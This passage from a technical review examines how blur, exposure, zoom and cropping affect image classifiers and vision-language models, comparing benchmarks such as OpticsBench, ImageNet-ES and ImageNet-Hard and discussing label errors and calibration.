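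*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a follow-up with the same design, added a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than those of a 2-billion-parameter version stored at the same reduced precision (0.98 against 0.80, averaged over conditions), while stated confidence improved only from 0.61 to 0.69. Most of those conditions were not blurs. The two papers also show that results on 100 images can be unstable. The same 2-billion-parameter model, at full precision and under the same darkening, got 22% right in the first paper and 60% in the second, dated one day later. The follow-up took more care to accept replies that ignored the requested format, which may explain part of the gap.

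Token probability is not a dependable warning of wrong answers for every model, either. Erol measured it for a later model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, using open questions about 2,000 unblurred pictures. Only 55.6% of the answers were right, but their average probability was 0.999. None was below 0.9, so a program that asked for a new photograph below that threshold would never have asked for one.

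## Whether artificial blur predicts mistakes on real photographs

Most accuracy figures for blur come from photographs that were blurred by software after they were taken. ImageNet-C and the tests on VGG-16 both start from image files that don't record how far away objects were, and except for zoom blur, they blur the whole frame in much the same way. If this imitates real blur poorly, a benchmark could give the wrong estimate of how much blur reduces accuracy, or make the wrong classifier look better.

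Blur in a camera varies with distance, colour and position in the frame. It varies with colour because glass bends blue light more than red, and with position because lenses are usually sharpest near the centre. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Cho, 2026) collected 700 photographic lens designs and computed blur kernels from them. Far from the centre of the frame, the kernels were often lopsided and complicated.

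Real blur also happens before the camera turns light into pixel values, while most simulated blur is applied afterward. Suppose blur mixes a white area and a black area equally. The sensor receives half the light of the white area, and a simple tone curve (light raised to the power 1/2.2) turns that into a pixel value of about 186 out of 255. Averaging the finished pixel values, 255 and 0, gives about 128. Lamps and reflections therefore leave brighter smears in real photographs than in most simulated ones.

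Lee and colleagues measured how much these details matter for deblurring. They trained a network on simulated blur, had it sharpen real out-of-focus photographs, and scored how closely the results matched sharp versions of the same scenes. Training on the full simulation gave a score of 24.74 decibels, where higher is better. Replacing the lens kernels with Gaussians of matching size lowered the score to 22.34, and leaving out the camera's processing and noise lowered it to 23.49. Ignoring depth reduced the score by only 0.2 decibels but left visible faults along the edges of objects. These details could matter much less to a classifier, which only has to choose the right label rather than reconstruct every pixel.

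### Blur computed from lens optics

OpticsBench tests classifiers directly. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, built it by replacing the disk kernel of ImageNet-C with kernels derived from the physics of lenses. An ideal lens turns the light from a point into a wave that converges on a single spot. A real lens deforms this wave, and optical engineers describe the deformation as a weighted sum of standard shapes called Zernike polynomials. If W is the deformation in wavelengths and P is 1 inside the round opening of the lens and 0 outside it, then

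kernel = | Fourier transform of P × exp(−2πiW) |²

The calculation is repeated for red, green and blue, so the kernels can also produce coloured fringes. Müller and colleagues used four groups of deformation. Astigmatism brings lines in different directions into focus at different distances, coma gives each point a tail like a comet's, and trefoil gives each point three arms. The fourth group combines defocus with spherical aberration, in which the rim and the middle of the lens focus light at different distances.

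A wider kernel does more damage whatever its shape, so the researchers matched each one to an ImageNet-C disk. They compared how much contrast the two kernels left at different spatial frequencies and how similar test charts looked after blurring. They blurred the images at their final size of 224 by 224 pixels, so no later resizing could weaken the blur. OpticsBench adds colour and realistic shapes to the blur, but it applies one kernel to the whole image, so the blur does not vary with depth or position.

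The results for a ResNeXt-50 show how much the shape matters. The network had trained on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and had a top-1 accuracy of 77.4% on clean images. The last two columns are for a second copy, trained with OpticsAugment, which blurs training pictures with the new optical kernels:

| Kernel | Strength 3 | Strength 5 | Strength 3, OpticsAugment | Strength 5, OpticsAugment |
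|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 25.28 | 11.68 | 49.46 | 20.82 |
| Astigmatism | 22.98 | 10.26 | 55.90 | 19.88 |
| Coma | 26.64 | 18.66 | 55.04 | 41.50 |
| Defocus and spherical | 23.50 | 10.80 | 55.00 | 21.26 |
| Trefoil | 25.98 | 17.04 | 56.78 | 38.78 |

At strength 3, the ordinary network's scores under all five kernels are within 4 points of each other, so the disk gives a good estimate of the overall damage. At strength 5, coma and trefoil do clearly less harm than the disk. Imperfect matching may explain part of that gap, because no lens kernel can match a disk on every measure.

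The disk is a much worse guide to which network copes best. Müller and colleagues ranked 70 networks on the full ImageNet validation set under each kind of blur, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of networks in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. The average value between the disk and the optical kernels was 0.276. Ignoring ties, about 64% of pairs kept their order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

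Many of these reversals probably involve networks with similar scores. On ImageNet-100 at strength 3, for example, EfficientNet-B0 beat DenseNet-161 by 0.2 points under disk blur but lost to it by 1.4 under astigmatism. The top of the ranking was steadier. Vision transformers were always among the best five, and ResNet-50 networks trained with heavily altered images were in the top ten at several strengths. A network that ranks near the top under disk blur will probably also do well with a real lens, but the order of two mid-ranked networks under disk blur is a poor guide to which will do better with one.

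The kernels are also rather large for this purpose. Müller and colleagues note that real lenses rarely blur a whole picture as much as the stronger settings do. They describe the kernels as an upper bound, although a distant pedestrian only tens of pixels tall could be blurred this severely relative to their size.

OpticsAugment blurs each training picture with a randomly chosen optical kernel and mixes the result with the original in random proportions. Averaged over all strengths and optical corruptions, it raised ResNeXt-50's accuracy by 21.7 points, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.8 points. Four other networks also improved on blurred pictures, and their accuracy on clean images changed by between −2.0 and +1.0 points. The disk kernel was not used in training, and at strength 3 ResNeXt-50 gained 24 points on it, compared with 28 to 33 on the other four kernels. Training on several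 realistic kernels therefore helps with an unfamiliar one, but less than with the kernels used in training. On a set of 19 general degradations, including noise and weather, ResNeXt-50 gained 6.8 points on average, but little on JPEG compression or low contrast.

Single deformations are also a simplification, because real lenses mix several. In a 2025 successor to OpticsBench, Müller, Braun and Keuper added kernels that combine deformations to represent 100 real lenses.

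### Blur that follows distance

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) accounts for depth, which OpticsBench leaves out. To imitate a shallow depth of field, the program divides the scene into layers by distance, picks a near or far region to keep sharp, blurs each layer according to its distance from that region, and combines the layers. To imitate camera shake, it turns the picture into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera along a path and combines the views, so that near objects blur more than distant ones. A separate network fills in surfaces that come into view as the virtual camera moves.

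Blurring by depth needs a distance for every pixel, which ImageNet doesn't include. Kar and colleagues showed that a depth-estimating network can supply plausible values, so the method works on ordinary photographs. It is also fairly fast. Blurring 128 pictures by depth took 0.87 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.54 seconds for uniform defocus.

The strengths match those of ImageNet-C, meaning that the altered pictures are on average equally similar to the originals by a standard measure. But equally similar pictures could differ greatly in how hard they are to classify. Focusing on the whippet can badly blur the trees behind it without removing anything the network needs, while focusing on the trees blurs the dog, and uniform blur always affects both.

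Kar and colleagues report that networks trained to resist degradation lost much of their accuracy on the new set, and that results on that set agreed well with those from photorealistic rendering. But most of their experiments used networks that estimate depth or surface orientation. The experiments are good evidence that testing with uniform blur misses some failures, but not that depth-dependent blur would change how classifiers rank.

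### Blurry photographs and other natural tests

A more direct check uses photographs that were blurry when taken. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes plus the word "blurry", and gathered 1,000 pictures from 100 classes. They concluded that performance on artificial blur tracks performance on real blur.

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) gives error rates from the same test for two ways of altering training images. DeepAugment passes each picture through an image-processing network whose internal workings have been randomly disturbed, and AugMix blends several simple alterations of the same picture.

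| Training | Defocus | Frosted glass | Motion | Zoom blur | Mean of the four | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | 48 | 60 | 51 | 61 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41 | 53 | 39 | 48 | 45 | 51.7 |

All the models tested ranked similarly on real photographs and on the mean of the four artificial blurs, but artificial blur predicted the size of improvements less well. Adding AugMix lowered the error rate by 10 percentage points on artificial blur and by 2.5 on real blur. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate on real blur is uncertain by about 3 points either way. The difference between the models with and without AugMix is more certain than that because both were tested on the same photographs, but it is still small.

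The gain on blurry photographs from using both methods probably doesn't come from better accuracy in general. On clean pictures from a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues report a slightly higher error with both methods (8.0%) than with DeepAugment alone (7.5%).

The blurry photographs from Flickr have no sharp versions to compare them with, so when a classifier mislabels one, the cause may be the blur, poor light or an unusual angle. Pictures that people choose to post and describe as blurry are also not a typical sample of blurry photographs, and many are probably blurred on purpose. The test shows which models classify such pictures more accurately, but not how much accuracy blur alone removes.

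Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They ran 204 models under 213 test conditions to find out whether robustness to artificial changes comes with robustness to natural ones, meaning differences between collections of unaltered photographs. Because models that are accurate on ImageNet tend to be accurate elsewhere too, they subtracted the accuracy that this trend predicts:

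effective robustness = accuracy on the new test set − accuracy predicted from ImageNet

As an invented example, suppose one model falls from 80% accuracy on ImageNet to 75% on a new test set, and another falls from 90% to 76%. If the trend predicts 70% for the first and 80% for the second, their effective robustness is +5 and −4 points. The second model has lower effective robustness even though it is more accurate on both sets.

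Taori and colleagues then looked at models that had special training, a modified design or extra data. They compared each model's result on artificial corruptions with its effective robustness on four natural test sets:

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to artificial corruptions |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet, objects in a variety of scenes | −0.01 |
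| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, video frames | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust, video frames | 0.52 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models, and one of 0.61 for about 37%. So a good score on artificial corruptions is almost no guide to results on ImageNetV2, no guide to results on ObjectNet, and a moderate guide to results on video frames. One likely reason for the difference is that video frames contain more motion blur and compression than chosen photographs. Taori and colleagues leave the cause open, but they found that training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on YTBB-Robust by 6.3 points, and that training it on a mixture of noise, low contrast, motion blur and compression raised it by 5.0.

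The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Hendrycks and colleagues compared artificial blur with real blur. Taori and colleagues averaged results across 38 corruptions, many of them unrelated to blur, and compared that average with results on collections that differ from ImageNet in ways that may have little to do with image quality, such as showing a chair lying on its side. Training on blurred pictures wouldn't obviously help a network recognize that chair.

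The two groups also agree on some results. Hendrycks and colleagues found that no method of altering training images helped classifiers much on Google StreetView pictures of shop fronts from a new country. Taori and colleagues found that the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects that Hendrycks and colleagues had made.

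Their results come closest to disagreeing on single corruptions. Accuracy under Gaussian blur predicted accuracy on new collections better than accuracy under most other corruptions did, yet models trained on Gaussian blur had little effective robustness on those collections. A model's score on blurred pictures may therefore reflect some broader quality that training on blur does not provide. Overall, the evidence supports using artificial blur to choose a classifier for blurry photographs, but offers little support for using it to predict accuracy on unfamiliar photographs in general.

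### A camera pointed at a screen

Pictures from Flickr are real, but researchers don't control how they are taken. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to control the conditions while still using a real camera. They displayed 2,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 of ImageNet's classes, on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly, with the ceiling lamps on or off. They used automatic exposure for some photographs and different combinations of shutter speed, aperture and ISO (the setting that amplifies the sensor's signal) for the rest. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

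The test half covers 1,000 images at 27 manual settings: three shutter speeds from 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second, three apertures from f/5 to f/16, and three ISO values from 250 to 16,000. Between the extremes, the exposure time changes by a factor of 250, the aperture's area by about 10 and the amplification by 64. Together, they can change the picture's brightness by a factor of more than 160,000, so images at the extremes are bound to be nearly black or nearly white.

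The same settings can hardly change the blur. A flat screen facing the camera is all at one distance, so if it is in focus at f/16, it should be nearly as sharp at f/5. Nothing on the screen moves, so a long exposure causes no motion blur if the camera is steady. If this inference from the set-up is right, ImageNet-ES mostly measures how well classifiers tolerate bad exposure and noise. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a glowing screen may not reproduce how light falls on solid objects, and suggest using real objects or printed photographs.

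Top-1 accuracy varied enormously with the exposure, as these figures show. "Best setting" is the manual setting that gave the highest accuracy on the test photographs.

| Model | Original images | Automatic exposure | All 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, more data, DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
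| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

OpenCLIP-h, an open version of CLIP, has 632 million parameters, while EfficientNet-B0 has about 5 million. Yet EfficientNet-B0 is more accurate on photographs taken with the best exposure setting than OpenCLIP-h is on photographs taken with automatic exposure. For a fixed camera in a known place, changing the exposure could therefore improve accuracy more than changing the model. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, since the researchers picked the best setting after seeing the results.

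Surprisingly, ResNet-50 was less accurate with automatic exposure than it was on average across 27 settings, some of them extreme. The dark room may be partly responsible, because a camera that measures brightness across the whole frame would register mostly darkness and overexpose the screen. If so, the unusual scene would have lowered the accuracy of every model in the table, and automatic exposure might do much better outdoors.

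Baek and colleagues also tested whether training on artificial alterations helps with these photographs. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 1,000 images, adding different alterations each time:

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, with simple colour changes | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, with DeepAugment and AugMix as well | 57.4 | 49.1 |
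| Cropping, resizing and flipping, with half the images replaced by photographs of the screen | 51.8 | 55.8 |

Training with DeepAugment and AugMix gained 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but lost 1.3 on the real photographs, while training on photographs of the screen gained about 6 points on their own test. The screen photographs contain almost no added blur, so the loss doesn't show whether tolerance of blur carries over to real photographs, and it needn't contradict the Flickr result, in which the same two methods did well. In the larger table, by contrast, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix leads the plain one by 11.2 points over all settings. That model also had more training data, so its lead may not come from the alterations. The fine-tuning set of 1,000 images was very small.

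### Camera settings for the classifier

A camera could choose its exposure to suit the classifier. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method called Lens, which photographs a scene at several settings and keeps the picture that the model classifies with the highest confidence. The researchers who developed Lens also made a second dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which contains static scenes under further combinations of light and camera settings.

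Confidence is a risky guide, since a model can be sure of a wrong answer. Im and colleagues instead compare each photograph's internal features, the numbers inside the network, with those that ImageNet pictures typically produce. They keep the most similar photographs, make altered copies of them, discard the copies with uncertain predictions and let the rest vote. They call the method MVP, and tested it on a version of CLIP that scores 87.6% on the original images:

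| Photographs given to CLIP | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 48.98 | 37.65 |
| The most confident of 27 settings (Lens) | 82.45 | 61.13 |
| Several settings, chosen by features, with a vote (MVP) | 87.85 | 67.28 |

Im and colleagues added changes to the colours and brightness of finished photographs to seven methods that adapt CLIP to each new picture. None of the methods improved noticeably on automatic exposure, and the best score on ImageNet-ES fell from 58.17% to 57.29%. Later adjustments cannot restore detail where the sensor has recorded pure white.

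These gains depend on the scene staying still. Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds, and a running dog would leave the frame in that time. With six photographs, MVP still reached 86.65% and 63.79%, but a moving subject would look different in each one. In dim light, a longer exposure would also reduce noise but add motion blur, a trade-off that doesn't arise when photographing the screen. Im and colleagues suggest uses such as surveillance cameras and inspection, where the scene is mostly still.

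Baek and colleagues also conclude that the picture people find best is not always the one the model classifies best. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 got 79.0% right at the best camera settings, 4.5% at the worst and 34.4% with automatic exposure. Some photographs taken at the best settings were so pale that a person would struggle to make out the object, while some taken at the worst were easier to make out. Occasionally the model did better on a photograph of the screen than on the original image.

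The evidence that people and models disagree is weaker than the accuracy figures. It comes from a qualitative comparison of example photographs, which can't show how often they disagree. A setting with 4.5% accuracy can still produce a few legible pictures, and those are the ones people notice. Automatic exposure may also be a poor measure of human taste in a dark room, since people might dislike the pictures it produced there too. In a fair test, people would name the objects in the same photographs and say which photographs they preferred. Without that test, the safer conclusion is that automatic exposure can be far from the best choice for a classifier, whether or not people would have liked the picture.

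## How zoom and framing change the answer

Zoom changes the framing of a picture without smearing it, unlike zoom blur. Most experiments zoom by cropping existing photographs, because cropping can produce many framings from one photograph.

A classifier can make mistakes when an object is too small in the frame, because few pixels of detail remain. If a whippet is 400 pixels long in a phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, resizing the shorter side to 256 pixels shrinks the dog to about 34 pixels, roughly the width of two patches in a standard vision transformer. A crop that is too tight can also cause mistakes, by cutting off the dog's head or removing the grass and lead that the network has learned to associate with dogs.

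### Small objects and missing surroundings

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied apparent size directly. They cut the labelled objects out of ImageNet images, filled the holes with software, and pasted each object onto a background of 224 by 224 pixels at one of three sizes. An ordinary ResNet-50, which gets 76.13% of the original validation images right, had these top-1 accuracies, in per cent:

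| Width of the object, in pixels | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 38.62 | 32.53 | 8.71 |
| 84 | 56.46 | 52.47 | 28.44 |
| 112 | 65.87 | 64.16 | 46.58 |

When objects were pasted onto their own backgrounds, doubling their width from 56 to 112 pixels raised accuracy by 27 points, while moving them from the corner to the centre raised it by at most 6 points. The last column suggests that much of the accuracy on the smallest objects came from their usual surroundings. The pasted objects were rectangles squeezed into squares, which probably explains part of the drop in accuracy from the original images. This distortion can't easily explain the differences between sizes, since objects of all three sizes were squeezed in the same way.

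If a photograph contains several objects, framing also affects which of them the network names. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a re-annotation of ImageNet, ranked the objects in each picture by area and compared them with classifiers' answers. The models matched the largest object in 50–59% of pictures and the fifth largest in only 8–10%. One answer can match only one of several different labels, so frequent matches with the largest object limit how often the models can match the others. Still, in a photograph of a whippet and a park bench, cropping out half of the bench could easily change the label from "park bench" to "whippet".

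Removing an object's surroundings lowers accuracy less than shrinking the object, at least on ImageNet. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) masked everything outside the annotators' boxes around the labelled objects, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.75% to 68.02%. Some of that loss may come from the mask itself, since the training photographs contain nothing like it.

### The best of 324 framings

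The main experiment by Taesiri and colleagues asked how many mistakes a better framing could correct. They resized each picture so that its shorter side had one of 36 lengths, from 10 to 1,024 pixels, and kept its proportions. They then divided it into a grid of three by three cells and cut a square of 224 by 224 pixels around the centre of each cell, adding black borders where the picture was too small. This gave 36 × 9 = 324 versions of every picture. A picture counted as correctly classified if the network got any one of them right:

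best-of-N accuracy = (pictures with at least one correct answer among N versions) / (all pictures)

A greedy search also picked the 36 versions that together covered the most pictures. These are some of the results, in per cent, for ImageNet and for ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them:

| Network | ImageNet, standard crop | ImageNet, best of 36 | ImageNet, best of 324 | ImageNet-A, standard crop | ImageNet-A, best of 324 |
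|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16 | 85.19 | 90.03 | 1.75 | 42.23 |
| VGG-16 | 71.37 | 92.30 | 95.30 | 2.69 | 58.27 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 94.46 | 96.78 | 0.21 | 66.68 |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 75.75 | 95.05 | 97.19 | 9.64 | 78.03 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03 | 94.19 | 96.78 | 71.28 | 98.45 |
| Random guessing | | 3.60 | 32.40 | | 100 |

ResNet-50's 96.78% is an upper bound on the accuracy that choosing a crop could achieve, because the calculation uses the correct label to pick the crop. The whippet photograph counts as correct even if 323 versions produce "Italian greyhound" and only one produces "whippet". A real program would have to pick that version without knowing the label.

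The 32.4% in the last row is 324 divided by 1,000 classes, which assumes a guesser who never repeats a class. Independent random guesses would include the right class about 28% of the time. ResNet-50 does far better than either figure, but chance is easy to beat, because a network whose predictions vary among a few similar breeds will often predict each of them at least once in 324 attempts. In the blur experiments, VGG-16's top-5 accuracy on sharp pictures was 90.88% from a single view. Its best-of-many accuracy with 324 views is 95.30%, so much of the apparent benefit of zoom could come from allowing more guesses.

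Wrong labels are another reason for caution. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) checked ImageNet's original labels against a recent re-annotation and found that 11.1% of them named nothing the annotators had found in the picture. A classifier that named only objects actually present would therefore score at most about 89% against the original labels, so at least about 8 points of ResNet-50's 96.78% must come from answers that match a wrong label.

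Guo also tried the 324 crops on the pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified from the centre crop. At least one crop produced the original label for 90% of the correctly labelled pictures and for 78% of the wrongly labelled ones, presumably because some crop happened to frame a similar-looking object. The 12-point difference suggests that better framing reveals some objects, but also that getting the original label from at least one of 324 crops is weak evidence that the network recognised anything.

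AlexNet's 90.03% is higher than the 87.8% that Taesiri and colleagues quote for ConvNeXt, a 2022 network, on one crop. They suggest that classifiers may have improved since 2012 largely by getting better at locating the relevant part of an image, and less by getting better at identifying what is there. I don't think the comparison is strong enough evidence for that, because AlexNet was counted as correct if any of 324 crops gave the right label, while ConvNeXt was scored on a single crop.

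Zooming in corrected more mistakes than zooming out. ResNet-50 could correctly classify 7.59% of ImageNet pictures only after zooming in and 0.40% only after zooming out. The choice of scales favoured zooming in, since 26 of the 36 enlarged the picture beyond 224 pixels and only nine reduced it below that. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, the share that needed zooming out rose to 2.23%, probably because a drawing has little texture to magnify and its overall shape matters more.

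All five networks trained on ImageNet misclassified every version of 0.39% of ImageNet pictures, even with a second set of accepted labels. Some of these pictures were too dark or blurred, and others showed the object in a rare form or contained a misleading shadow. Several showed many objects, but the accepted labels covered only some of them.

### Centre bias in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet

Taesiri and colleagues calculated the upper bound separately for each of the nine positions to find out where the useful crops lay. The centre was the best position in every test set. It beat the worst position by between 1 and 5 points in most sets, but by about 25 points in ImageNet-A and 23 in ObjectNet, for which people photographed objects from prescribed viewpoints and against prescribed backgrounds. The researchers attribute the centre bias in ObjectNet to the long, narrow frames of phone cameras.

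Because of this bias, enlarging each ImageNet-A picture and keeping only its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 14.58%. The paper gives the starting accuracy as 0.09% in its text, 0.21% in its main table and 0.17% in a later table, and attributes the difference between the tables to software versions. The gain is at least 14 points from any of these baselines.

ResNet-50 starts near zero on ImageNet-A because the dataset's collectors kept only pictures that ResNet-50 networks got wrong, so almost any new framing was bound to raise its score a little. But networks that had no part in the selection, including the vision transformer ViT-B/32, also improved when the centre was enlarged, so selection can't fully explain the gains.

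The centre bias shows that a model can improve on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet by getting better at recognising small central objects. People who report progress on these datasets usually treat ImageNet-A as a test of unusual objects and ObjectNet as a test of unusual poses. Clutter may also contribute to mistakes. An automatic detector found more objects in ImageNet-A pictures than in ImageNet pictures of the same classes, even though annotators had chosen ImageNet-A pictures that clearly showed a single object of interest. The same comparison for ObjectNet was barely significant (p-values of 0.02 and 0.04).

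*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) tested models on ObjectNet photos cropped to the box around the object. Cropping improved accuracy by about 10–15% relative to previously published results, and by 20–30% when the same code was used for both the full photos and the crops. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. The models were still much less accurate than on ImageNet, so pose or appearance probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

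The same seems true of ImageNet-A. After enlargement and centre-cropping, ResNet-50 still got about six pictures in seven wrong. It classified at least one of the 324 versions correctly for 66.68% of pictures, although 324 independent guesses among the set's 200 classes would include the right one about 80% of the time. For the other third of the pictures, the network was wrong at every scale and position tried. In a blind annotation, Guo found wrong labels on only about 10% of ImageNet-A pictures, too few to explain these failures. Both sets do test unfamiliar appearances, but a higher score alone doesn't show whether a model has become better at recognising those or at recognising small objects in cluttered scenes.

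### Why CLIP does worse on tight crops

Enlarging the centre helped all the ImageNet-trained networks on these two sets, but CLIP was most accurate at the standard scale and did worse when the picture was enlarged or shrunk. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP may already pick out the important region by itself, so further zooming mostly removes useful information. Or it may need some background, because a tightly cropped object is unlike the pictures it was trained on. The second explanation fits CLIP's training, which paired captions with whole pictures.

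Another result in the same paper makes me doubt that missing background is the main cause. When everything outside the object's box was masked, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.03% to 74.46%, a much smaller loss than ResNet-50's. Masking keeps the whole object at its original size, whereas enlarging the centre by a fixed amount can cut off parts of the object and magnifies the rest. Those changes may do more harm than losing the background. However, the masking test used ImageNet and the zoom test used ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so nobody has separated these causes on the same pictures.

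Cropping can also help CLIP if the crop follows the object. *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (2023) used a detector to find the object first, and classification improved, especially for small objects. The paper explains that CLIP mixes irrelevant surroundings into its description of the picture, which matters most when the object fills little of the frame. In tests on cropped objects, *Alpha-CLIP* (2023) enlarged the boxes around the objects by a factor of 1.5, which left a margin of surroundings. For CLIP, a loose crop around a small object is therefore safer than a fixed zoom into the middle.

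### Averaging over zoomed views

Without the correct label, a program can still classify several zoomed views and combine the results. Taesiri and colleagues tried two simple rules. If pᵢ(k) is the probability of class k in view i, then

mean score of k = (p₁(k) + … + p_N(k)) / N

max score of k = the largest of p₁(k), …, p_N(k)

and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The rules can disagree. Suppose three views give "whippet" probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and give "Italian greyhound" 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05. The mean favours the greyhound, at 0.42 against 0.37, while the maximum favours the whippet, at 0.9 against 0.6. The maximum helps if only one view frames the object well, but a single confident mistake can also decide the label.

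Here are the top-1 accuracies, in per cent, with views that zoom in:

| Test set | ViT-B/32, one crop | Mean | Max | CLIP, one crop | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.75 | 79.31 | 74.35 | 75.03 | 74.45 | 70.01 |
| ImageNet-A | 9.64 | 14.29 | 24.69 | 71.28 | 68.16 | 76.57 |
| ObjectNet | 30.89 | 33.92 | 32.88 | 66.32 | 58.10 | 60.20 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 41.29 | 40.06 | 39.90 | 87.74 | 83.54 | 84.12 |
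| ImageNet-Sketch | 26.83 | 20.89 | 19.74 | 58.23 | 56.06 | 51.88 |

Averaging helped ViT-B/32 on photographs but harmed it on drawings and renditions. It lowered CLIP's accuracy on every set in the table. An older procedure, which averages ten mild crops (the four corners, the centre and their mirror images), raised ViT-B/32 to 77.87% on ImageNet and CLIP to 77.00%. Much of the benefit on ordinary photographs therefore comes from averaging several views, whether or not they zoom in far. The researchers also chose the zoomed views using ImageNet's correct labels, which probably inflates the 79.31% slightly.

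Taesiri and colleagues' more elaborate method builds on MEMO, which briefly retrains the network on each test picture. MEMO makes 16 altered copies of the picture and averages the network's predicted probabilities across them. It then adjusts the network to lower the entropy of that average, to push the network towards the same confident answer for every copy. The adjusted network then classifies the original picture. Taesiri and colleagues replaced MEMO's usual alterations, which include rotations and colour changes, with random resized crops.

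Across three versions of ResNet-50 and five test sets, average accuracy was 36.75% without MEMO, 39.26% with MEMO using its usual alterations and 39.54% with MEMO using random crops. MEMO also ran about 1.6 times as fast with the crops. Even so, the plain ResNet-50 reached only 1.31% on ImageNet-A, compared with 14.58% from enlarging the centre. Retraining with crops did improve results on drawings and renditions, which simple averaging did not. MEMO trains the classifier to give altered copies of an image the same label, but that label can be wrong.

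### ImageNet-Hard and its label errors

Taesiri and colleagues then built a benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, from pictures that seemed to be misclassified however they were framed. They ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and related test sets, kept the pictures it misclassified in all 324 versions, and removed many with doubtful labels, which left 10,980 images. In 2023, ResNet-50 classified 14.74% of them correctly, ViT-B/32 18.52%, and the best network, EfficientNet-L2, 39.00% with a large input of 800 by 800 pixels. CLIP's own score of 1.86% is a poor measure of its general quality, because the set consists of pictures it had already misclassified.

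Pictures that a model always gets wrong are more likely to have wrong labels. When Guo applied the rule of 324 failures to ImageNet's validation images, 3.3% of the pictures remained, and 53.6% of those had a wrong label. Manual checks made the released benchmark cleaner, but 32% of its images from ImageNet still have no correct label among the accepted answers. Taesiri and colleagues had estimated 14.7% label noise over the whole set.

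By 2026, the best of Guo's 103 models scored 62.5% on the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 39.00%, which covers all the sources. On pictures that contain at least one ImageNet class, correcting the labels raised the same model's score only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The correction turned 26% of its errors into successes, but 13% of its original successes had matched labels for objects that weren't in the picture. So the set remains hard even with better labels, though many individual pictures seemed hard only because they were mislabelled.

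### Vision-language models that zoom before answering

Current vision-language models can ask for a closer view of a picture, or receive one from a program. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, tested six commercial models on 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. They compared three ways of sending each picture. The first sent the whole photograph, and the second added up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original file to a reduced overview. In the third, a two-step zoom, the model first gave the coordinates of the region it needed and then received that region with the overview. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

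| Model | Whole photograph | Tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

The two OpenAI models scored low on whole photographs mostly because the service rejected many files as too large. It refused 215 of the 601 pictures, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.0% on the rest. In other cases the service often shrank the photograph, but that explains only part of the gain from using tiles. On 304 questions Claude received the picture at full size, and tiles still raised Haiku's score by 12.2 points and Sonnet's by 5.3.

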